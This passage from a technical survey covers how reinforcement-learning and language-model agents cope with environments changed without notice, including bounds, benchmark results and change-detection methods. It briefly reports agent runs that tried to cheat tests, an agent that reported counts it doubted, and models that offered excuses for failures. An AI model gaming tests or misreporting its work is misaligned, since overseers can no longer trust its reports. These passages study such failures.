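Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, track the overlap of the two distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the existing overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t remains. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.134 after two hundred steps. Adding up the rewards on the part that no longer overlaps gives

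```
| V_new − V_old | ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − ε))
```

where r is the largest change in the expected reward for any state and action. The old and new bounds are close for tiny changes and then separate quickly. With γ = 0.99 and no change in the rewards, the largest possible value is 100, and the bounds are:

| Probability moved per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
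| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

"Optimal" means that no smaller bound can hold for every pair of MDPs with the same γ, ε and r. Lobel and Parr prove this with an example that reaches the bound exactly. In one MDP, the agent earns 1 on every step. In the other, it earns 1 − r per step, and on each step it falls with probability ε into a state that it can't leave and where it earns nothing. In terms of the robot's battery, the change adds a second way for the run to end, so the run continues to the next step with probability γ(1 − ε) instead of γ.

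A bound that is optimal in this sense can still be useless for a particular task. For the rusty door, the bound is 9.59 out of a maximum of 10, while the actual loss is 0.449. The worst case requires a permanent failure, which a rusty door doesn't cause. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to improve what a model learns to predict, since a better analysis of the same quantities can't improve the bound. That is right if only ε and γ are known. The factors for the rusty door show that knowledge of the task, such as whether a failure is recoverable, can shrink the bound much further.

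### When a nearly correct model is no help

When a change affects only a single transition, the rest of an agent's knowledge is still true but may not help it recover. Jiang (2018) proves in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that a model that is wrong about one state-action pair can be as useless as no model at all if the agent doesn't know which pair is wrong.

His example is a grid with a reward behind a wall that has one gate. An episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle or reaches the reward. The model is correct everywhere except at the gate, which it represents as solid wall. Under this model no policy can earn any reward, so the agent has no reason to try one part of the wall before another. If the wall has a thousand segments, the agent needs about five hundred attempts on average, the same as an agent without a model.

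The formal proof uses a choice among many actions, each leading to its own state. In each state the agent gets a reward with probability 0.5, except in one special state, where the probability is 0.5 + ε for some small ε. A model that assigns 0.5 to every state is wrong about one state. With or without this model, finding the special action takes on the order of the number of actions divided by ε² attempts. Because this number grows with the number of actions, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a number of real attempts that is polynomial only in the number of model errors, the length of the task and the required accuracy.

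This result is about how hard it is to find a better policy, which is a separate question from how much the old policy loses. An agent that never finds the special action loses only ε in the formal construction, but loses all the reward in the grid. The result also describes a worst case, where the single error hides exactly the information the agent needs.

Jiang looks for conditions that exclude such cases. His sufficient condition is that the model stays optimistic after any subset of its errors is corrected, meaning that its best value is at least the true best value. Optimism before any correction isn't enough, because a model could show a gate in the wrong place. Once the agent had bumped into the wall there and corrected the error, the model would again show a solid wall.

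The robot's old model meets this condition when the door rusts. It predicts a value of 0.976 before the correction and 0.81 afterwards, and the true best value is 0.81. The robot tries the door, gets less than predicted, corrects p and takes the detour. If the door had started rusty and then been oiled, the old model would predict 0.81 when the true best value is 0.976, and a robot following it would take the detour and never test the door. Optimism therefore holds more easily when a change removes opportunities than when it creates them.

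Under this condition, Jiang gives an algorithm that follows the model's best policy, compares the results with the model's predictions, and replaces the model's transitions wherever it has enough data. The number of real attempts it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of errors and the fourth power of the task's length, but doesn't depend on the number of states. A second algorithm, for simulators that can't be edited, ends the simulated episode wherever it detects an error. This algorithm needs fewer attempts, but it avoids anything it has marked as wrong, even a rusty door that is still worth using.

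Both algorithms have to alternate between the model and the real environment. Jiang proves that if an agent collects all its data without consulting the model, no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee, even with an optimistic model. With a frozen policy, this process never begins. The operator's model may need only one correction to give the right answer, but somebody has to compare its predictions with results to make that correction.

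### Small errors in long tasks

The rusty door is a large change to one step, but a small change to every step can also make a long task fail. Suppose an agent with terminal access has to run 50 commands, each of which works with probability 0.99, and any failure ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If a software update lowers the reliability of each command to 0.97, the success rate falls to 21.8%.

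The identity shows how the loss builds up. Each command is 0.02 less reliable, and the cost of that depends on the chance of reaching the command under the new conditions and the old chance of finishing from there:

```
Σ_k 0.97^(k−1) × 0.02 × 0.99^(50−k) = 0.605 − 0.218 = 0.387
```

The first command contributes 0.012 to the loss and the last only 0.0045, because by then the agent has usually failed already.

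*Predict the Reward, Not the World* bounds the accumulated difference by the smaller of 1 and the number of steps times the error per step. Here the product is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the bound allows a fall from certain success to certain failure. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument limits the fall to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.636. The actual fall is smaller still because many of the tasks the update could have spoiled would have failed anyway.

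These figures depend heavily on how failure is scored. If the agent gets credit for each command it completes before its first failure, the expected number falls from 39.1 to 25.3, a drop of 35%, while the success rate for the whole task drops by 64%. If the agent can notice a failed command and repeat it once, with an independent chance of success, the success rate is 99.5% before the update and 95.6% after it. The same update lowers the success rate much less in this case because a failed command does much less harm, as at the robot's door.

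The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the 3% of failures all came from a server that was down for entire tasks, 97% of tasks would succeed. Average per-step reliability is therefore not enough to predict the success rate of a long task.

### States the policy never saw in training

So far, the change has only made the robot visit familiar states more often. A change can also take the robot to new states. Suppose the door still opens with probability 0.8, but the floor is now slippery, and when the robot fails to open the door it slides into a side room, X, which it never visited during training. In X, one action leads back to A and another leaves the robot in X.

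What the robot loses depends on which of these actions its policy happens to choose in X:

| Policy's action in X | New value at A | Fall in value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| go back to A | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0 |
| stay put | 0.800 | 0.176 | 0.155 |

The identity gives the right answer in both cases. The one-step error at A is 0.2 × 0.9 × (V_old(X) − V_old(A)), where V_old(X) is 0.878 if the policy goes back and 0 if it stays. Each value is correct for its policy before the floor was waxed, but no training run passed through X, so we can't tell which one applies from any amount of training data. The two policies have identical training records, yet one loses more than eight times as much as the other.

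A neural network policy will output some action in X. The action may be sensible if X resembles rooms the robot knows, but it was never tested in training. *Approximate Planning* therefore lists sufficient coverage of states and actions among the conditions for a small error, along with a class of models that can represent the true environment.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the difference between real and simulated reward into a response error, from the same states and actions giving different rewards, and a state-displacement error, from the policy reaching different states. The paper bounds the displacement error by the largest magnitude of the simulated reward multiplied by the distance between the two distributions of states. This bound applies even when nobody knows what the policy will do in unfamiliar states, but it can't distinguish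 the robot that walks back from the one that stays.

Kearns and Singh assume the worst about states where data is missing. Their agent counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and its model replaces all other states with a single dead end that gives zero reward. If rewards are never negative, a policy's value in this model can't exceed its true value, apart from estimation errors in the known states. For the robot on the waxed floor, the model gives a value of 0.8. The most favourable assumption, that X is worth as much as reaching the goal, gives 0.98. The true value lies between these limits, but calculating them requires the new transition probabilities at A, which a robot relying on its old training data doesn't have.

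## Language-model agents in environments changed without notice

A language model agent's weights stay fixed while it works, but its policy uses memory, so it can respond to a failure, like the robot that pushes twice and then takes the detour. For example, an error message can lead it to a different next command. In 2026, several research groups tested how often agents recover this way when nobody tells them about a change.

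### Breaking what a successful run relied on

A random change makes a poor test. If the robot always pushes the door, a collapsed floor on the detour through room D2 doesn't affect it. If the experimenter also jams the door, no policy can reach the goal. A useful test jams the door and leaves the detour open, so the experimenter has to know which route the robot takes.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, apply this idea to terminal tasks with an automated pipeline called AGNI:

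1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the runs and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable directory or a particular version of a tool.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions, then writes the modified environment and a new reference solution. The instruction and the grading criteria stay the same.
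4. The pipeline keeps the change only if the new reference solution passes, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 solves the changed task at least once in eight new attempts. It also rejects a change if a successful run didn't have to adapt, or if any run tried to cheat the tests.

In one task, the agent has to count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The changed environment stores the same logs in UTF-16, an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters of these words. The usual search command then reports zero matches, with no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also questioned the zero counts, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway. As with the robot's lamp that stuck on green, the agent gets a normal-looking reading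 that is wrong.

The pipeline keeps only changes that break the old solution, so its results show how often agents recover when a route that used to work is blocked, not how often an ordinary software update breaks an agent. Singh and colleagues also chose the final test pairs to cover low, medium and high difficulty, so the average loss depends partly on that mix.

It is also unclear how natural the changes are. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the 345 test changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but it had also written them. Some are everyday faults, such as a stray carriage return in the first line of a script. Others look contrived, such as a fake copy of a system command that does not launch one server, while the real command still works from another folder.

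### How far success fell

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). Each model had five attempts at each task, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The success rates before and after the change, in per cent, were:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
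|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
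| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average adaptation gap, meaning the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones, was 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. Every model had a lower success rate on the changed tasks in all three collections. Deterministic tests, rather than a language model, decided whether each run succeeded, although a language model helped choose the tasks.

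The gap between a model's success rates on the original and changed tasks is a misleading way to rank adaptability because it can't be larger than the original rate. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps, 14.7 and 12.4 points, but GPT-OSS-120B kept only 48% of its original success rate while Kimi-2.6 kept 83%. Skill on the original tasks also doesn't guarantee skill on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini started above DeepSeek-V4-Flash but kept 66% of its success rate, compared with 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

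GPT-5.5's scores are biased in two opposite directions. The pipeline kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve, which favours it. The changes also target GPT-5.5's habits, which should hurt it more than a model with different habits. The second bias is probably small, because every model used the changed component in between 91% and 99% of its runs on the changed tasks.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

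An agent can fail a changed task because it doesn't know what has changed, or because the task has become harder even for an agent that knows. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues used the instruction to tell the agent exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. On Endless Terminals this recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information, as it does for a planner that needs only the correct p for its door.

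The agent could often have found the missing information. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run and label the turns at which the agent saw evidence of the change, recognised that something was wrong, identified the cause and got past the obstacle with a revised strategy. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the problem in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and got past the obstacle with a revised strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

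The revision figures explain less than they seem to, because a revision counts only if it clears the obstacle, and an agent that does so has usually done most of what it needs to succeed. The rates for identifying the cause are more informative, but the judge was given each run's final result when labelling it, and sometimes labelled runs of its own model. GPT-5.5 also ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran in a mode without reasoning. Reasoning can make a large difference, as GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.2% with reasoning switched off.

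Weaker models often repeated actions that had already failed. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Two runs of the same model could also differ. In one task, the changed environment blocks `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. Singh and colleagues describe two GPT-5.4-mini runs of this task, both of which got the error "Operation not permitted". One read the launch log, started the server without `nohup` and completed the task. The other kept using `nohup` and failed the task.

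### What reinforcement learning did to the gap

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with several methods. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a task and makes the more successful ones more likely. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. Each training set held 8,000 environments. The changed environments came from AGNI, in some cases paired with the original version of the same task. The results on held-out Endless Terminals tasks were:

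| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, unchanged environments | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, unchanged environments | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the environments changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, half the environments changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
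| paired, and the model labels each action's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO raised scores on the original and changed tasks by about the same proportion. This widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model kept nearly the same share of its original-task score when the environment changed, so the wider gap is not evidence that training made it more brittle. Training on changed environments improved both the gap and the share kept, with almost no loss on the original tasks.

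Despite its gap of 42.4, ECHO had a success rate of 26.3% on changed tasks, close to the 27.6% from unpaired training on changed environments, even though ECHO used no changed environments. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to predict the terminal's output is better at telling when the output is wrong, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this.

In the last row of the table, the model has to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failed command if it had followed the failure with a command labelled as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures followed by one of these labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

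The same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 generates. The gain on TB-Lite was also small in absolute terms, with success on changed tasks rising from 2.7% after ordinary GRPO to 5.0% after paired training.

### A hidden rule that drifts

In AGNI, the change is already in place when the run begins. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn a rule before changing it. In one scenario, the agent is a production planner who sees eight numbers about a work order and chooses among four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. Only three of the numbers matter, and the agent has to find out which ones and the direction of each one's effect.

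An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see what every action would earn in them. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A previously irrelevant number replaces one of the three that matter, and the effect of another reverses.

Calibrated accuracy, the main measure, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. In each case, the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If p̄ is the agent's average score and b̄ is the average for random choices, then

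```
calibrated accuracy = (p̄ − b̄) / (1 − b̄)
```

Random choices therefore score 0% on average, and perfect choices score 100%. Of the eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6-Sol with 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 52.9%. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest with 8.1%.

The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

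To measure the drift's overall effect, Wang and colleagues reran seven of the models with a rule that never changes. They report an average gain of 6.2 percentage points, and a gain of 9.4 points from a different modification that gives the agent more evidence. These averages leave out Qwen3.5-9B. With all seven models included, the gains are 5.3 and 10.3 points, which are improvements of about 16% and 32% over their average score of 32.7%. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model, wasn't part of these comparisons, so the drift's effect on its score is unknown.

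The averages hide large differences between models. Without drift, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points but GPT-6-Sol only 0.6. GPT-6-Sol made about 99 different test queries per episode with drift and 57 without it, so extra testing after the change may have offset much of the harm.

The extra evidence was the agent's own record. The standard version deletes past cases and chosen actions from the agent's context, leaving only the rewards and the test cases that the agent invented, while the modified version keeps everything. Wang and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that agents are bad at gathering evidence for themselves. That is reasonable, but most deployed agents would keep their recent history, so the standard version is somewhat artificially hard. More evidence can also do harm after a change. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points with the full record. It almost stopped repeating old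 tests, which left it little chance of finding out that its evidence was out of date.

Forcing agents to test more didn't improve their accuracy. The average number of different queries rose from about 43 to 63, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a statistically insignificant change.

Agents had particular trouble with reversals, correctly reporting only 10.8% of them, compared with 33.5% of changes to which numbers mattered. In the production scenario, the rule at first required stronger action when a line's output was slowing, but later required it when output was speeding up. GPT-6-Sol ran two tests that differed only in this trend, and the results showed the new direction. It then chose the strongest action for an order on a slowing line, which was the worst of the four options, and still reported the old direction at the end of the episode.

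### Many disturbances at once

The key-collecting grid game of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka has other disturbances besides the shifts in weather and abilities described earlier. Dangerous squares can spread, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent to a fixed landing square. Some squares also follow a hidden rule. If the agent interacts with one while its energy is high, the square yields a key fragment half the time, but if its energy is low and danger is nearby, the square becomes dangerous too.

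Each model played 50 games on each grid size. The success rates with everything switched on were:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the order of the top three models is weak evidence of which is best. The main results also don't include a matching set of games without disturbances, so readers can't calculate an adaptation gap from them.

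The tests of single factors were so small that one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the software moved it every 10 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the moves did some of the agent's exploring for it. A change in the transition function can therefore help an agent that would otherwise have stayed stuck.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds unannounced failures to more realistic software. Its 47 tasks use more than 300 tools, including simulated chat, shopping and flight applications. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, compare the final state of the software with the correct one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while three volunteers using the same interface averaged 93.6%. Some models produced excuses for a failure instead of trying to work around it. The scores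 also depend on the length of the tasks and the number of tools, so they don't isolate the effect of the failures.

### Discovering unknown rules in ARC-AGI-3

All these results describe particular models, most of which already have successors. The clearest evidence of how fast agents are improving in unfamiliar environments comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent gets no instructions and has to work out from the screen what its actions do and what counts as winning.

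According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players. The score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore result from solving levels using many actions as well as from failing to solve them.

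Two kinds of test set-up are in use, and their scores aren't comparable. In ARC Prize's Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
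| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The first row shows the best score at the launch in March 2026. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores for Astra. Like for like, the score rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in about six months. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules.

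The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model retains between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard set-up. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning after every move has to reconstruct the rules repeatedly. In POMDP terms, its input no longer contains all the evidence for its belief.

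GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores need more caution because they may not cover the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 7.8% with 38.3%, almost a fivefold increase, but the title of OpenAI's own account gives a threefold increase (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Part of the rise may also come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 may also be fairly simple once the agent can interpret the screen, since *DiG-bench* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty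 to perception.

Even if the whole rise is genuine, it doesn't carry over directly to changed environments. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and still solved 74.5% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks, so the two tests must depend on largely different abilities. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the first move that it doesn't know the rules, so it has every reason to experiment. In an AGNI task, the terminal looks like thousands of others, and the agent has to start doubting an assumption that has nearly always been true. Astra's skill at discovering rules should help once that doubt arises. A test like AGNI could measure whether it arises more often in Astra than in GPT-5.5, but Astra wasn't among the seven models in that study.

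## How an agent can tell a change from bad luck

The agents in the AGNI tests had to start doubting an assumption that had nearly always been true. A robot that never gave up on its door would push a broken one until its battery died. But the door fails one time in five even when nothing is wrong, so a robot that gave up at the first failure would often take the slow detour for no reason.

### How many failures are enough

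Suppose there is a 5% probability that the door broke permanently before the run began. A broken door fails every time, while a working one fails 20% of the time. A failure is therefore five times as likely if the door is broken, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds of a broken door by five.

| Failures in a row | Odds that the door is broken | Belief that it is broken | Best next action |
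|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | push |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% | push |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% | push |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% | take the detour |

After two failures the door is more likely broken than not, yet the robot should still push once more. If the door is broken, another push delays the detour by a step and lowers its value from 0.81 to 0.729, a loss of 0.081. If the door works, pushing once more and then taking the detour if necessary is worth 0.946, as calculated earlier, a gain of 0.136 over leaving now. If b is the belief that the door is broken, leaving is better when

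```
0.081 b > 0.136 (1 − b),   which means b > 0.63
```

The agent only needs to look one push ahead here because each failure makes the next push less worthwhile. The best policy is to push the door up to three times and take the detour if all three fail.

| Policy | Value if the door works | Value if it is broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always push | 0.9756 | 0 | 0.9268 |
| push up to four times, then detour | 0.9754 | 0.531 | 0.9532 |
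| push up to three times, then detour | 0.9746 | 0.590 | 0.9554 |
| push up to twice, then detour | 0.9702 | 0.656 | 0.9545 |

Having a limit on failed pushes matters far more than its exact value. Compared with always pushing, stopping after three failures loses 0.001 when the door works and gains 0.590 when it is broken, so it is better on average if the probability of a broken door is above about 0.16%. The robot will sometimes give up on a working door, because such a door fails three times in a row in 0.8% of runs. Among the runs in which the robot gives up, the door works in 13%.

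The result is also not very sensitive to the prior. With a prior of 1% the robot should stop after four failures, and with 0.1% after five, because each additional failure offsets a prior five times smaller. Only with a prior of zero would the robot never stop, however often it failed, as in the earlier case where it gave a locked door zero probability. A trained policy usually has no explicit prior, and its training determines how many times it fails before stopping.

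The calculation depends more on the door's normal failure rate. If a working door failed half the time, each failure would only double the odds that it was broken. If a working door never failed, one failure would show that it was broken. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, make this distinction for environments in general. When an agent's policy is fixed and transitions are deterministic, reaching new states is good evidence of a change, but when transitions are random, the same action can lead to different states by chance, so the agent has to compare frequencies.

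### Watching for a change that can come at any time

The 5% prior covers only whether the door broke before the run, but a door in daily use can break at any time, perhaps after thousands of successful pushes. If the robot weights every past push equally, the old successes outweigh the new failures, which is why one of the planners described earlier needed 168 failures to react to a jammed door.

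CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this problem. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each attempt, the detector compares how likely the outcome x was under the new and old probabilities and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum S:

```
S ← max( 0, S + ln [ P_new(x) / P_old(x) ] )

raise an alarm when S ≥ h
```

To detect a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.1, each failure adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and each success subtracts ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. While the door works, the sum drifts down by 1.36 per attempt on average, but the maximum keeps it from going below zero. Failures after a long run of successes therefore don't have to make up for a large negative sum. Once the door has rusted, the sum rises by 1.15 per attempt on average until it crosses the threshold h.

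A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Setting the threshold h to ln 1,000 (about 6.9) guarantees an average of at least 1,000 attempts between false alarms. At this threshold, five failures in a row raise the alarm.

The average rise per attempt after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how different the new outcomes are from the old ones:

```
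D = Σ_x P_new(x) ln [ P_new(x) / P_old(x) ]

delay ≈ ln(mean number of attempts between false alarms) / D
```

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay to a first approximation. With one false alarm per 1,000 attempts, the formula gives these delays for the door:

| New p | D | Attempts to detect the fall from 0.8 | Best action at the new p |
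|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 245 | push |
| 0.4 | 0.382 | 18 | push |
| 0.29 | 0.605 | 11 | take the detour |
| 0.1 | 1.146 | 6 | take the detour |

The delay of 245 attempts does the robot no harm, because pushing is still the best action at p = 0.7. Any fall in p large enough to make the detour better would show up within about 11 attempts.

In the earlier example of tasks with 50 commands, most tasks failed when the reliability of each command dropped from 0.99 to 0.97. The divergence per command is only 0.013, less than half that of the door's fall to 0.7, so many tasks could fail before the record of single commands gave clear evidence of a change. In such a case, it helps to monitor the success of whole tasks too.

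The delay formula is also a rule of thumb. It is close for the fall to 0.1 but overestimates the delay for the fall to 0.7. For small changes, a threshold of 6.9 produces false alarms much less often than once per 1,000 attempts. A lower threshold, tuned to give one false alarm per 1,000 attempts, would detect the fall to 0.7 in fewer than 100 attempts.

CUSUM assumes that the new probability is known in advance and that outcomes are independent until the change. Both assumptions often fail in practice. If the new probability is unknown, an agent can run several detectors, each set to a different value. Dependent outcomes can cause false alarms. For example, if the package server is normally busy for an hour at a time, the agent will see long runs of failures, and a detector built for independent failures will report them as a change.

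The robot also needs more evidence to raise an alarm than to take the detour. It should leave the door after three failures because an unnecessary detour does little harm, but it should wait for five failures in a row before raising an alarm, since that might summon a repair crew.

A robot that has learned only action values has no P_old, so it cannot compute the ratio. Lee and Shim list several substitutes, including unusual rewards, errors in value predictions and disagreement among an ensemble of learned models. Their own method treats each run as a string of visited states and counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. For the door, a run in which the first push works is "A, goal" and a run with two failures is "A, A, A, goal", so they differ by two deletions. Lee and Shim report that such measures separated changed from unchanged runs in benchmark environments with artificial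 changes, even with noise. The method needs no rewards or model of the environment, but it does need runs that the change has affected.

### Changes that leave no evidence

Suppose somebody removes a wall, so that the detour now reaches the goal in one step. The better route is then worth 1, as with the second door in an earlier example, and a robot that keeps pushing the old door has a regret of 0.024 in every run. The robot never detects the change because nothing it sees has changed.

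This is a dormant change, an undisclosed change that leaves everything the agent observes under its current policy unchanged. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define it for an agent that will receive a new task at some later time. A change is dormant under the policy π if, for every length T up to that time,

```
Pr_old(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T | π) = Pr_new(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T | π)
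```

for every possible sequence of states and actions. A sufficient condition is that the policy never takes an action in a state where the old and new transition functions differ. The robot meets this condition because the change affects only the detour.

Since the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the delay formula gives no finite answer. Neither more data nor a better statistical test will help, because any statistic computed from the robot's runs has the same distribution before and after the change.

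Whether a change is dormant depends on the policy as well as on the change. If the robot took the detour once, it would discover the missing wall. In the earlier case of two buildings with a green lamp, by contrast, the robot could not tell the buildings apart no matter what it did.

Nguyen and Huynh focus mainly on lost abilities. A robot may have a weak joint that its current task never uses, and an industrial plant may have a fault in a reserve pump. The loss has no effect until a new task needs the joint or the pump. By then there may be little time to diagnose the problem.

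### Probing for a weak joint

The method in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* tests each unused part by moving it before the next task is known. The designers prepare a library of short movements, each aimed at one part. For each movement, they predict how a healthy machine would respond and how it would respond if that part had a known fault, such as a motor delivering only 35% of its normal force.

1. The machine makes a test movement and subtracts the healthy prediction from the observed response.
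2. It measures how far this difference points in the direction that the known fault would produce.
3. It sorts the resulting score into one of a few bins. Calibration runs have established how often each bin occurs with each fault, so Bayes' rule can update the belief about which part, if any, is faulty.
4. It chooses the next movement by the expected reduction in risk per unit of cost.

The exact score also indicates how weak the part is. The method uses this information only when the score's bin is more likely with a fault than without one. Otherwise, random noise in a healthy joint could produce a confident estimate of a fault that doesn't exist. The severity estimate never affects the belief about where the fault is, so an error in the estimate can't distort that belief.

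After a few further test movements, the controller scales up its commands to compensate. If G is the fraction of force that the joint still delivers, the scaling factor is

```
c = E[G] / E[G²]
```

For a joint known to deliver half its force, the correction c is 2. If the joint is equally likely to be healthy or at half force, c is 0.75 / 0.625 = 1.2, which is more cautious. The method then calculates a lower bound on the machine's performance at each possible task. If the bound for a task is too low, the machine uses a designated fallback policy for that task.

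Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven alternatives, including random probing, on simulated robots. On four of these robots, with two recovery movements allowed, the averages were:

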